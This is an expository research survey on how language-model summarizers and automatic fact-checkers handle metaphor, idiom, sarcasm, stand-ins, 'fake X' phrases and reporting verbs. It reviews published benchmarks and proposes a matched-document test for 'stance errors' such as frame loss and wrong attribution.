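Writers can signal the same kind of distance with scare quotes, like those around "failed" in the news item about the dam. They look the same as the marks around a direct quotation, and their meaning depends on the context. In "Some 'groupies' were following the band", the writer may find the word insulting, doubt that it fits these people, or only mean that they wouldn't normally use it.

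Suppose a report contains the sentence "The council's 'experts' approved the gate." The summary "Experts approved the gate" would present as fact a description the writer put in doubt. "The council called them 'experts'" would also be wrong if the council never used the word. "The council's so-called experts approved the gate" keeps the doubt. But if a writer puts quotation marks around "spillway" only because it is a technical term, "so-called spillway" would add a doubt the writer never had.

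### From matching sentences to word associations

Three benchmarks from 2022 test whether a model can match a figurative sentence with a literal one. FLUTE has about 9,000 pairs of sentences covering sarcasm, similes, metaphors and idioms. The model has to label whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, and generate an explanation. On IMPLI, which uses a similar method for idioms and metaphors, the models of the time reliably accepted correct literal versions but did badly on similar-looking pairs in which the literal sentence didn't follow.

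Fig-QA pairs metaphors that have opposite meanings, such as "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a turtle". For each one, the model has to choose the correct literal reading, here that the computer is fast or that it is slow. A model could choose correctly by simply associating turtles with slowness, but that association would be misleading in a text about how long a computer lasts.

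Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, looked for such associations in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In one experiment, the model suggested 20 replacements for the one metaphorical word in a sentence, once with the sentence and once with the word alone. Some associations were the same both times. Ye and colleagues suggest that these associations may help with familiar metaphors but bias the reading of new ones, where context matters more. So a good score doesn't prove that a model worked out the metaphor from the text.

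A low score can also be misleading. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B scored 51 percent on one set of sentence pairs when it answered directly and 78 percent when it reasoned first. Another model had already replaced the metaphors in these pairs with literal wording, so the low score seems to come from the task format rather than the metaphors.

Tests of sarcasm often require even less. According to *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), resources such as *SarcasmBench* (2024) mainly check whether a model labels a text as sarcastic. A summarizer also has to know what the sarcastic person thinks, and a model could correctly label "What a bargain" as sarcastic but be unable to say that the treasurer found the gate too expensive. The older *Sarcasm SIGN* (Peled and Reichart, 2017) came closer to the summarizing task. It collected 3,000 sarcastic tweets, each with five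 plain versions written by people, to train a program to restate such tweets literally. The paper mentions summarization among the tasks that sarcasm can disrupt.

There is some evidence that models internally represent the difference between figurative and literal uses. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity, related to how concrete a word is. The classifier scored 95.2 out of 100 on a collection of English idioms. The score is the chance that it ranks a random idiomatic use above a random literal one, so guessing would score 50. This shows that the information is available in the model, but not that the model would use it when writing a summary.

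### When models know an idiom too well

"Water under the bridge" can also be literal, as in "Engineers measured the water under the bridge." A summarizer that takes this sentence as a remark about an old quarrel has mistaken a literal report for a figure of speech, which is close to false framing.

Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested models on both figurative and literal readings of idioms. They collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English, and put them in sentences and short dialogues. About 80 percent of the idioms also had a literal use. The model chose among the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models.

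| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0 | 35.2 | 98.6 | 40.2 |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, UAE Arabic | 97.2 | 76.8 | 99.2 | 72.1 |
| Twelve with less digital text | 86.7 | 58.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 |

The models seem to have relied on memorized meanings of the idioms. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 identified the figurative meaning 97.8 percent of the time without any context, so context can't have helped much. Mixtral, an older and generally much weaker model, did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini on literal uses in all three groups of languages. A model that has memorized an idiom less well would be less likely to choose its figurative meaning.

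But the question was "What does the phrase mean?", which invites a dictionary definition. Many people would give the figurative meaning of "water under the bridge" if asked this, even after reading about engineers. A question about the event, such as "What did the engineers measure?", would better test how the model interpreted the sentence. The scores are therefore good evidence that these models can define idioms, but weaker evidence that they would misread a literal use in a summary.

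Overall scores can also hide differences between models and people. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), people and four models, including GPT-4, rated 240 sentences for traits such as sarcasm and idiom. Their ratings were similar overall, but the models differed from people in which sentences they rated alike, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Larger and newer Gemma models didn't come much closer to the human patterns.

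### Free rewriting

Choosing the right paraphrase from a list is easier than writing one, because the correct one is already there. No published test seems to measure how often free summaries preserve the meaning of metaphors, idioms or irony, and the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

A translator has to express an idiom's meaning in new words. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), people rated models' translations on a scale up to 3. Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45, compared with 2.20 for holidays. The models also left idioms untranslated more often than any other category. Summarizing in the same language should be easier, since the summarizer can copy an idiom and leave the reader to interpret it.

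Automatic grading may not catch these errors. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that most grading systems rate a literal translation of an idiom higher than an idiomatic one. Only Gemma 4 31B and the larger versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid consistently rate the idiomatic one higher.

*Reading with Intent* (2025) examines how models answer questions from sarcastic sources. When one model first rewrote sarcastic but accurate passages in neutral language, other models' answers improved by an average of 2.8 percent. The effect is small, but the questions were factual, and a model can often find a date or a name without detecting the sarcasm. The effect could be larger for questions about the writer's opinion.

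Image generators can take figures of speech literally. Given the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one system drew a coach in front of a banner with a tiger on it. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* and found that 32 to 62 percent of the images for such comparisons contained the animal or object in a way the prompt didn't call for. In 7 to 28 percent, it spoiled the picture, for example by giving the coach a tiger's head. The other unwanted appearances were milder, like the banner.

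The researchers kept only prompts that had already caused this error in at least one of three images by Google's Gemini, so the rates don't apply to ordinary prompts. A picture also has to show something, while a summary can just say that the coach is fierce. But Huang and colleagues found the same error with things that the prompt negated or placed in somebody's imagination. Inside the open-weight systems, words such as "no" and "like" got less attention than ordinary words. If language models have a similar weakness, they might lose figurative frames for the same reason they lose other frames, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

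### Why a stick can be a horse

When a text describes a stand-in, its summary has to deal with an object that is really there. In his 1951 essay *Meditations on a Hobby Horse*, the art historian Ernst Gombrich discussed a child who rides a stick and calls it a horse. The stick doesn't look much like a horse, and it isn't a portrait of any particular one. Gombrich argued that it represents a horse because it can substitute for one in the game, where the important thing about a horse is that you can ride it.

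A summarizer can't identify stand-ins by resemblance alone. The organisers of the dam drill used mannequins, but sandbags would also have worked for practising how to lift people into a boat. The reader learns what the objects represent from how people use them.

A program can also mistake a likeness for the real thing. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, retell a story by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about an early program that wrote captions for photographs. Given a picture from Spain of a bronze statue of a man on a horse, the program wrote "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building".

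### A fifth field

Suppose the report on the drill says, "Boats picked up forty mannequins." This is a literal report, and it is true. Two quite different summaries would be faithful to it: "Boats picked up forty mannequins" and "Boats practised rescuing forty people". The four fields give us no way to check the second, because they don't connect the mannequins to any people. We need one more field for what the stand-in represents:

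| Content | Holder | Commitment | Frame | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats picked up forty mannequins | The reporter | Certain | None | Forty flood victims |

The extra field shows that "people" is acceptable after "practised rescuing" but not after "picked up". The same field works for other stand-ins, as in these invented examples:

| Source | Stand-in | Stands for | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|---|
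| A boy pointed a toy gun at a guard. | The toy | A gun | A boy pointed a gun at a guard. |
| The new alarm system lists "Test Person, 1 Example Street, missing". | Placeholder data | A resident's record | A resident of Example Street is missing. |
| A volunteer played the mayor in the drill. The log says, "Mayor has broken leg, 9:20." | The volunteer | The mayor | The mayor broke her leg in a drill. |
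| The drug cured mice bred to have a form of the human disease. | The mice | Human patients | The drug cures the disease. |

The mistake in the summary about the mayor is easy to miss because the summary keeps the word "drill". Film reviewers often do the reverse and write that an actor "dies in the last scene" when they mean the character.

The field doesn't determine what a reader can conclude about the thing represented. The placeholder entry is not evidence that anyone is missing. Results in mice are some evidence about patients, which is why researchers use mice. "The drug cured mice and might help patients" could therefore be a fair summary if the researchers say so. A toy gun can have real effects, because a guard who thinks it is real may shoot.

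### The ham sandwich and the bill

A waiter who says "The ham sandwich wants his bill" is talking about a customer. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg used examples like this to study transferred reference, in which a speaker uses the name of one thing to refer to another that is connected with it. The word "his" shows that the reference has shifted, since it fits the customer and not the sandwich. The connection depends on the setting. Restaurant staff can tell customers apart by their orders, but the same sentence would confuse a passer-by. *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (2024) includes a similar example from an aeroplane, in which a flight attendant says that "Seat 25D" won't sit.

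The fifth field applies here too, but the summarizer has to use it differently. "A customer wants the bill" is a good summary of the waiter's remark, but replacing the mannequins with people would be a mistake. The summarizer can tell the cases apart by asking what the verb is true of. The customer wants the bill, but the boats picked up the mannequins.

Transferred reference belongs to a wider group of expressions called metonymy, which includes "The bus decided to skip our stop". For *ConMeC*, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) collected 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had two people mark whether a given noun in each was metonymic. GPT-4o agreed with the final labels on 82.6 percent of the sentences. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 71.4 percent, because only 28.6 percent of the sentences were metonymic. GPT-4o found about 60 percent of the metonymic nouns, while BERT, a much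 smaller model trained on the same collection, found 74 percent.

A model can often miss a metonymy without harming its summary. It can repeat "The bus skipped our stop" without identifying the driver as the one who made the decision. Missing the metonymy matters more when the summary rewords the sentence. In one of Ghosh and Jiang's examples, a desk calls the school police, and replacing "desk" with "furniture" would make the sentence absurd.

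### Is a fake crowd still a crowd?

Some stand-ins are marked by an adjective. A clever thief is a thief, an alleged thief may or may not be one, and a fake gun usually isn't a gun. Linguists have traditionally called adjectives such as "fake" and "counterfeit" privative, meaning that the thing described is not what the noun names.

The linguist Barbara Partee argued that they don't really cancel it. According to the online summary *Partee (2010): Privative Adjectives*, her evidence includes the question "Is that gun real or fake?", which makes sense only if "gun" can cover fake ones. On her view, the adjective makes us stretch the noun:

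gun* = real guns and fake guns together

A fake gun then belongs to gun*, the wide sense of "gun", but not to the narrow sense. If a summary drops "fake", its readers lose the reason to use the wide sense and will read "gun" in the narrow one.

Whether a "fake X" is still an X also depends on the noun and the situation. People usually accept that a fake watch is a watch, because it tells the time. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, tested whether models draw the same conclusions as people. They used 28 phrases, each with two short stories. In one story for "fake concert", a band invents a concert to avoid tax, so no concert takes place. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band, so the fake concert is still a concert. The model rated whether the fake concert was a concert on a five-point scale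 from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". Any answer on the correct side of the scale counted as right, and "Unsure" always counted as wrong.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included five sample questions with ratings and when it didn't.

| Rater | Noun cancelled, with samples | Noun kept, with samples | Noun cancelled, no samples | Noun kept, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
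| People | 78 | 81 | – | – |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 68 | 93 | 79 | 93 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 61 | 93 | 86 | 82 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 79 | 68 | 75 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 29 | 96 | 64 | 75 |

When given sample questions, both Llama models and Qwen too often answered that the fake thing was still the real thing. That bias would encourage frame loss in a summary. Without the samples, it mostly disappeared, and Llama 3 70B showed none. According to the paper's text, Llama 3 70B did worse overall without the samples, but in its tables the model's score rises from 77 to 84 percent. There were only 28 stories of each kind, so one story changes a score by almost four points. The human scores mainly show how clearly the stories settled the question, so a model that beats them isn't necessarily better than people at this.

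The best models handled phrases they had probably never seen about as well as common ones. To test whether analogy could explain this, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that rated a counterfeit scarf, for example, by comparing it with a counterfeit watch. For each phrase, they measured how much the spread of ratings from the program and from Llama 3 70B differed from the spread of human ratings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On unseen phrases, Llama was closer to the human ratings, scoring 0.17 against the program's best score of 0.25. The program's errors also did little to predict Llama's. So Llama probably does more than draw analogies, such as combining the meanings of the two words.

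Without a story for context, Llama 3 70B's spread of ratings was close to the human spread for 75 percent of 798 phrases. One of its failures was "homemade cat". People were unsure whether this was a cat, presumably because they thought of a knitted one, but nearly all the models rated it as one. Llama 3 70B did better when it first wrote its own stories about a homemade cat, in which the cat was made of cloth or cardboard.

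Phrases with "homemade" may be harder to summarize than "fake gun", because the word "homemade" doesn't show that the noun might not apply. Ross (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, concludes that more than one class of adjectives can cancel a noun's literal meaning, and gives the example of a stone lion, which isn't a living lion. A summarizer with a list of warning words would catch "fake" and "toy" but miss "stone", "bronze" and "homemade".

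In one story that Llama 3 70B wrote, the organisers of a Christmas market worry about attendance and put out a "fake crowd" of mannequins. In another, a games company hires people to queue outside a shop. The model rated the mannequins as probably not a crowd and the hired people as definitely a crowd, as most readers would. But a model could get this right and still summarise the second story badly, for example as "A crowd of fans queued for the game", which leaves out that the people were hired to represent fans.

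## Would existing checks notice a stance error?

A summary that turns hired extras into fans can read well, so the only way to find the mistake is to compare the summary with its source. Nobody can do that by hand for millions of summaries, so researchers have built automatic checks. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds. One tests whether the source entails the summary, and the other answers the same questions from each text and compares the answers. Many newer checks split the summary into single claims and have a language model judge each one.

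We can try all three on the bad summary of the dam drill:

> The dam failed at nine o'clock on Tuesday, sweeping away forty people and flooding 2,000 homes. Engineers said that the dam is safe. The town, which allegedly held a safety drill that day, will at last get a beach.

### Does the news item entail the summary?

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text has to accept the statement too. An entailment model takes both and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral if the text neither entails nor contradicts the statement. A summary passes if the source entails everything in it.

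A perfect entailment model would catch most of the errors. A failure in a drill doesn't entail a real failure, and an estimate of what would happen if the spillway jammed doesn't entail that any homes flooded. "The mayor said the real dam is safe" doesn't entail that the dam is safe or that engineers said it was.

But even a perfect model could miss the false framing, because a strong claim entails weaker versions of itself. If the town held a drill, it is also true that the town may have held one. "Allegedly" is similar, since the reporter's own statement could count as an allegation. The model could therefore correctly judge that the sentence is entailed, even though the summary casts doubt on something the item states outright. Testing whether the summary entails the item would expose the error, because "The town allegedly held a drill" doesn't entail that it held one.

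### Do models respect "say", "know" and "pretend"?

Real entailment models also make mistakes, and reporting verbs are a known source of them. Linguists call a verb veridical if it commits the writer to the truth of what follows, as "knows" does in "The mayor knows that the dam is safe" and "claims" would not. *SETI* (2023), a test of entailment, uses 15 veridical verbs, including "know", "realize" and "discover", and 15 others, including "claim", "believe" and "estimate".

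Its veridical verbs also include "note", "admit" and "reveal", which writers often use to avoid repeating "said". A summary that reads "The mayor noted that the dam is safe" attributes the claim to the right person but also presents it as true. A check that treats "noted" and "said" as synonyms would miss this.

*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) tested whether models could combine two inferences (NLI, or natural language inference, is the field's name for entailment):

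s₁ entails s₂

f(s₁) entails s₁, if f is veridical

Together, these mean that f(s₁) entails s₂ if f is veridical.

For example, s₁ could be "The main gate jammed", s₂ "A gate jammed", and f "the mayor knows that". The models were trained only on examples with veridical verbs, and they failed when the verb was non-veridical. They seem to have classified each new example by its resemblance to the training examples. The result shows only that the models didn't learn the difference without non-veridical examples in training.

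Early chatbots did badly too. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) describes an experiment that placed statements under non-factive expressions, which don't present what follows as true. This made "neutral" the right label every time. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often than they had for the plain statements. GPT-4's answers shifted toward "neutral" but were still very often wrong.

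Word overlap doesn't explain this result, even though "the dam failed" repeats the news item almost exactly. The plain statements shared more words with the conclusions than the longer versions did, yet the models output "entailment" less often for them.

On FactBank, the best models of early 2025 were fairly good at identifying the author's own commitments, so they must have handled many reporting verbs correctly.

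"Pretend" has had less attention. *SETI* doesn't include it or "say". *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) divides verbs into two classes, factive and non-factive, which would put "pretend" and "say" together. This division is enough to show that neither "The crew said that the dam had failed" nor "The crew pretended that the dam had failed" entails that the dam failed. But it can't represent that the second sentence also suggests the dam didn't fail.

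Researchers disagree about whether even "know" always implies that what follows is true. The Polish study maintains, against other researchers, that there is a clear line between factive and non-factive verbs. Suzgun and colleagues list everyday uses that make the line look less clear, such as "I knew I was going to die out there", said by someone who survived. They suggest that context and the past tense allow such readings. Both are common in news reports, so a summary should usually keep the original verb.

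### Putting the same questions to both texts

A question-answering check picks a phrase from the summary, writes a question that the phrase answers, and looks for an answer in the source. If that answer matches the phrase, the phrase passes.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Likely answer from the news item |
|---|---|---|
| When did the dam fail? | Nine o'clock | Nine o'clock |
| How many homes flooded? | 2,000 | 2,000 |
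| What did the water sweep away? | Forty people | Forty mannequins |
| Who said that the dam is safe? | Engineers | The mayor |
| What did the town allegedly hold? | A safety drill | A safety drill |
| What will the town get? | A beach | A beach |

The check is good at finding the wrong holder, because "who said" is a natural question. It also finds the mannequins, but only if it includes a question about what the water swept away. The answer to "How many were swept away?" would be "forty" for both texts.

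The other errors go undetected because the questions already assume them. "When did the dam fail?" assumes that it failed. A careful model would reply that the dam failed only in a drill, but the older models that Basmov and colleagues tested often ignored "might have" when answering such questions. "Did the dam really fail?" would work better, but a program that builds its questions from phrases in the summary is unlikely to generate it.

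### When splitting removes the frame

Many checks split summaries into small claims because a long sentence can be partly right. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes decomposition, which divides a sentence into separate claims, and decontextualization, which rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. *CLATTER* (2025) describes a method that then counts a statement as supported only if the document entails every part of it.

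These steps can delete a frame before any judging begins. Suppose the splitter treats "said" and "allegedly" as padding:

| Sentence | Claim after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The town allegedly held a safety drill. | The town held a safety drill. | The item supports the claim, so the false framing disappears |
| Engineers said that the dam is safe. | The dam is safe. | The judge can't tell that the summary named the wrong holder |
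| The mayor said that the real dam is safe. | The dam is safe. | A strict judge marks a faithful sentence as unsupported |

The sentence about the mayor comes from the correct summary, so the same fault can hide errors and create false alarms.

Splitting can also distort descriptions of stand-ins. An example in *CLATTER* divides "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into parts that include "the doors are paint". A splitter that worked this way could turn "a toy gun" into "the object is a toy" and "the object is a gun".

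Decontextualization has the opposite risk, because it adds information. The bad summary mentions a drill in its last sentence, and a splitter might use this to write "The dam failed in a safety drill". The item supports that claim, but the summary doesn't contain it. Claimify, the system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), partly fixes this by putting inferred content in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If the claim read "The dam failed [in a safety drill]", a judge could see that the splitter had added the frame.

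Much depends on the splitter's instructions, and recent ones differ:

- *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four aims: one assertion per claim, coverage of the sentence's meaning, no lost entities and no near-duplicates. "The mayor made a statement" and "The dam is safe" would satisfy all of these except perhaps coverage of the meaning.
- *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model look for attributions and conditions before it splits, and keep quotations tied to their speakers. This should protect the mayor's "said" and the engineers' "if". But the list of relationships to look for has no entry for drills, jokes or fiction.
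- *TriQua* (2026) treats the existence of an opinion as the fact to check, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes "Critics expressed a positive view". This keeps the holder but makes the content vaguer.

The *TriQua* prompt also seems to set aside subjective judgements that have no attribution, because nobody can verify them. That is sensible for general fact-checking, but if a summary drops "the senator said" from an opinion, the opinion becomes an unattributed judgement, so the check would skip it and miss the error.

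Some of these tools don compare claims with the source. Liu and colleagues used four of them (FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore) to check claims in summaries against outside knowledge, so that true background information wouldn't be penalized. But such a tool would probably also pass a true claim that the summary states as fact when the source only quoted, supposed or pretended it.

### Where lists of errors put stance

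A check can flag an error under a label that hides what went wrong. The 16-type taxonomy of ambiguous summary sentences by Koupaee and colleagues classifies hypotheticals presented as facts as "decontextualization." In its example of this type, a conference speaker describes an imaginary cyberattack on the power grid to illustrate a point, and the summary reports a general warning about cyberattacks.

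Linguists applied the taxonomy to 770 sentences from meeting summaries. They found 131 ambiguous sentences and 14 cases of decontextualization, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 14 involved hypotheticals. Difficult metaphors and unclear pronouns both go under "other meaning phenomenon". Naming the wrong speaker isn't in the taxonomy because the researchers consider it a plain factual error that is easy to check.

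People found the task hard. Annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed every case.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the EBU published with their study of news answers, sorts errors into 38 types in seven groups. Stance errors appear in five of the groups:

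| Error | Example in the toolkit | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Frame loss | An assistant states a politician's opinion of NATO as fact | Distinguishing opinion from fact |
| Frame loss | Perplexity bases part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column | Sourcing |
| Frame loss | An assistant claims that the 2028 US election has already happened | Accuracy |
| False framing | After the 2024 election, Gemini treats Trump's re-election as hypothetical | Accuracy |
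| Wrong holder | ChatGPT credits Zelensky with a minister's words | Direct quotes |
| Unclear holder | Perplexity mixes opposing sides' claims about Ukraine and NATO | Providing context |

This arrangement suits editors, who need to know whether to fix a quotation or a source. It is awkward for measuring stance errors, because someone would have to pick them out of five groups. The toolkit gives examples of each type but no rates. The arrangement is still better than the list in the TikTok newsroom test, which left nearly everything under "miscellaneous".

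### Forecasts turned into facts

InFi-Check, which includes forecasts rewritten as facts, comes closest to giving a detection rate for frame loss. In one example, Bai and colleagues had a language model change a forecast that 2023 cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion into a statement that they had reached it, then work the false statement into an otherwise correct summary.

The test has 519 summaries, of which 252 are correct and 85 contain a predicate error. That category includes both these forecasts and swapped relations. The table shows how three models did on predicate errors after seeing one worked example. The counts leave out a few answers that the researchers couldn't process.

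| Model | Gave the right error type (percent) | Answered "No Error" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 3 of 85 |
| o3 | 81 | 1 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75 | 5 of 81 |

The models rarely missed these errors entirely, and in many of their wrong answers they flagged the error but mislabeled it. We can't calculate a rate for forecasts alone, but even if all three errors that GPT-4o missed were forecasts, it still detected most of the forecast errors.

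Errors in the test were probably easier to catch than errors in real summaries, though. The instructions asked for main-clause predictions that would change the meaning most when rewritten. That excluded predictions inside a reported claim, such as "The mayor said the dam might fail". Bai and colleagues also kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 had confirmed, which may have removed errors that are hard for models to detect.

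False alarms can matter as much as missed errors. GPT-5 marked only 41 percent of the correct summaries as correct. Some of these summaries may have contained real mistakes, since human annotators found problems in 2 of the 20 they checked, but that wouldn't explain most of the alarms.

Bai and colleagues also compared planted errors with FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people had marked the errors that summarizing systems made. Their measure was balanced accuracy:

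balanced accuracy = 1 − (share of errors missed + share of correct summaries flagged) / 2

Guessing would score 50 percent. The table covers all types of error, and the last four rows are models trained for fact-checking.

| Checker | Planted errors | Errors that systems made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| o3 | 87.3 | 76.0 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | 93.5 | 80.8 |
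| FactCG | 87.6 | 66.7 |
| ClearCheck | 81.4 | 70.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 68.4 | 70.8 |

The researchers trained their own model, InFi-Checker, on errors planted in the same way. Every checker except MiniCheck did worse on errors that systems had made on their own. So a check that catches nearly all planted forecast errors could still miss many cases where a summarizer drops the frame in ordinary use.

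### Asking a strong judge directly

Most of these failures come from how a check poses the question or from what the judge isn't shown. A strong language model might avoid most of them if it read the whole source and had to say who makes each claim and whether the source presents it as having happened. The dam item is easy to understand, and any good model of late 2026 could presumably explain that the dam's failure was part of a drill.

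Koupaee and colleagues have some evidence that the question matters. They noticed that models told that a summary was unfaithful could point out errors they had otherwise missed. So the researchers set up a debate among four copies of Llama 3 70B. Two started from the position that the summary was faithful and two from the position that it wasn't, and the four argued for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, other copies decided.

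| Method | Meetings: balanced accuracy | Meetings: agreement with people | Interviews: balanced accuracy | Interviews: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 68.2 | 0.38 | 56.2 | 0.00 |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1 | 0.40 | 63.1 | 0.20 |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75.1 | 0.50 | 66.6 | 0.33 |
| Three such debates, majority of copies | 78.1 | 0.57 | 69.3 | 0.39 |

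On summaries of meetings, debate between copies of the model hardly helped until the researchers assigned the positions, so the gain came mostly from making some copies look for errors. This also produced more false alarms. Asking a judge directly who holds each claim, and whether it is quoted, pretended, supposed or reported, would be a more precise way to make it look for stance errors, but the experiment didn't include such a question.

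A judge's own knowledge can lead it to misjudge a summary. Qi and colleagues built 1,336 test summaries, a third of them correct. The rest included an added description of a person or place that wasn't in the source, and half of these descriptions were true and half false. The judge had to tell the three kinds apart. GPT-4o scored 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for guessing, and true additions caused the most trouble. Some of this leniency is harmless, since many readers wouldn't mind being told that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom. But an equally lenient judge might accept "The dam is safe" because it believes the dam is safe.

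Letting the judge look things up raised GPT-4o's score to at most 0.50. Some of these methods also cut the source into pieces and fetch the piece that best matches each claim, so the judge may see the log's entry about the dam failing but not the word "drill". Showing the judge the whole source avoids this.

Liu and colleagues found that people and newer model judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that human-written summaries were more faithful on average. Graders who agree on averages can still disagree about many individual sentences, and the researchers compared individual scores only to rule out judges that performed badly. They add that subtle distortions, such as reversed cause and effect, remain hard to detect reliably. None of these studies reports how often a judge and a person agree on who made a claim or whether the source presents it as fact.

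## What test could find stance errors before deployment?

To check an ordinary summary for stance errors, someone has to read the source and decide what it presents as fact. People often disagree about this, and automatic judges can miss it when a summary drops a frame such as quotation or pretense. Test designers can avoid much of this problem by writing the documents themselves, because they then know the right answers in advance. No standard test of this kind seems to exist, so the design here is a proposal built largely from parts of published experiments.

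### Documents that differ only in frame

Each story needs two versions, such as these:

> On a cold morning, the Ostrey dam failed. The water reached the school by ten o'clock, and boats took twelve pupils off the roof.

> In a safety drill, the Ostrey dam failed. The water reached the school by ten o'clock, and boats took twelve pupils off the roof.

"The dam failed" is a correct summary of the first version, and "The dam failed in an exercise" is a correct summary of the second. Using the first summary for the second version omits the exercise, and using the second summary for the first version falsely adds one. The two opening phrases have the same number of words, so the framed version isn't longer. The place is invented, so the model can't use its training data to determine whether the dam failed.

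This test would present the same claim in different frames, as Basmov and colleagues did when they turned plain statements into hypotheticals and asked the same question about each version. Zahraei and colleagues measured the faithfulness gap with matched documents that instead share a frame and differ in their claims.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) used four versions of a note about an action an AI agent wanted to take. Three included a claim that the action was authorized, which was unmarked in one, marked as unverified in another and marked as verified in the third. The fourth didn't mention authorization. A source that leaves out the claim would be useful here too. If the source never mentions a dam failure, the model has invented any that appears in the summary, and a rater who reports one that isn't in the summary has misread it.

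The experiments on quotation, hypotheticals and fiction suggest five things to vary:

| Feature | Versions | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of frame | Drill, rumour, condition, plan, joke, novel | A model may handle "said" well and "if" badly |
| Position of the frame | Same sentence as the event, three sentences earlier, first line of the document | Readers have to remember a distant frame |
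| Punctuation | Quotation marks around "failed", or none | Models may rely on the marks too much or ignore them |
| Length of the source | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 words | A longer text has more to cut |
| Preparation | Whole text, cut into passages, summarized in stages | Software may remove the frame before the model sees it |

Testing each of the 324 combinations on 30 stories would take 9,720 framed documents. Choosing one combination as a baseline and changing one feature at a time reduces this to 13 conditions, or 390 framed documents plus their literal versions. This smaller test would miss features that cause errors only in combination. Position and cutting probably do, because a cut is most likely to separate an event from its frame when they are far apart, so the test should also vary those two together.

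### Questions for someone who sees only the summary

A rater reads the summary without the source and answers two questions:

- Did the dam fail? (Yes, no, the summary leaves it open, or the summary doesn't mention it.)
- Who says so?

A rater who had read the source might remember the drill and not notice that the summary left it out. Without the source, the rater is in the same position as the summary's real readers. The rater also doesn't have to judge faithfulness, because we can compare the answers with what we know about the document.

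The same rater shouldn't see summaries of both versions of a story. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* similarly gave its judge at most one output per source in each batch.

When an answer doesn't match, a second rater can read the source and identify the error. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has suitable questions for this step, such as whether the summary presents a speculative or conditional statement as a definite fact and whether it attributes a claim to the wrong source.

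A program that searches for words such as "drill" can't replace the rater. In Hu's experiment, the model Mistral 7B deleted the label "unverified" from 60 percent of the notes it shortened, but only 36 percent lost the meaning, because some notes without the label expressed it in other words. A note can also keep a caveat without connecting it to the claim. One contained the claim that an action "is authorized and within policy," followed by the separate sentence "Verification not available."

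### Two measures

The main results are two shares:

frames kept = framed items that the summary doesn't present as fact / framed items that the summary mentions

false framing = literal items that the summary doesn't present as fact / literal items that the summary mentions

Suppose we test 200 pairs. The dam's failure appears in 180 summaries of the framed versions, and 153 of these (85 percent) keep a frame. It appears in 190 summaries of the literal versions, and 19 of these (10 percent) falsely add one.

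We leave out summaries that don't mention the event because an omission isn't a stance error. But we should report how many we left out (20 and 10 here), because otherwise a model could improve its score by omitting every event with a difficult frame.

It takes both measures to expose a summarizer that treats every event alike:

| Summarizer | Frames kept | False framing |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 153 of 180 (85%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |
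| Writes "reportedly" before every event | 180 of 180 (100%) | 190 of 190 (100%) |
| States every event as fact | 0 of 180 (0%) | 0 of 190 (0%) |

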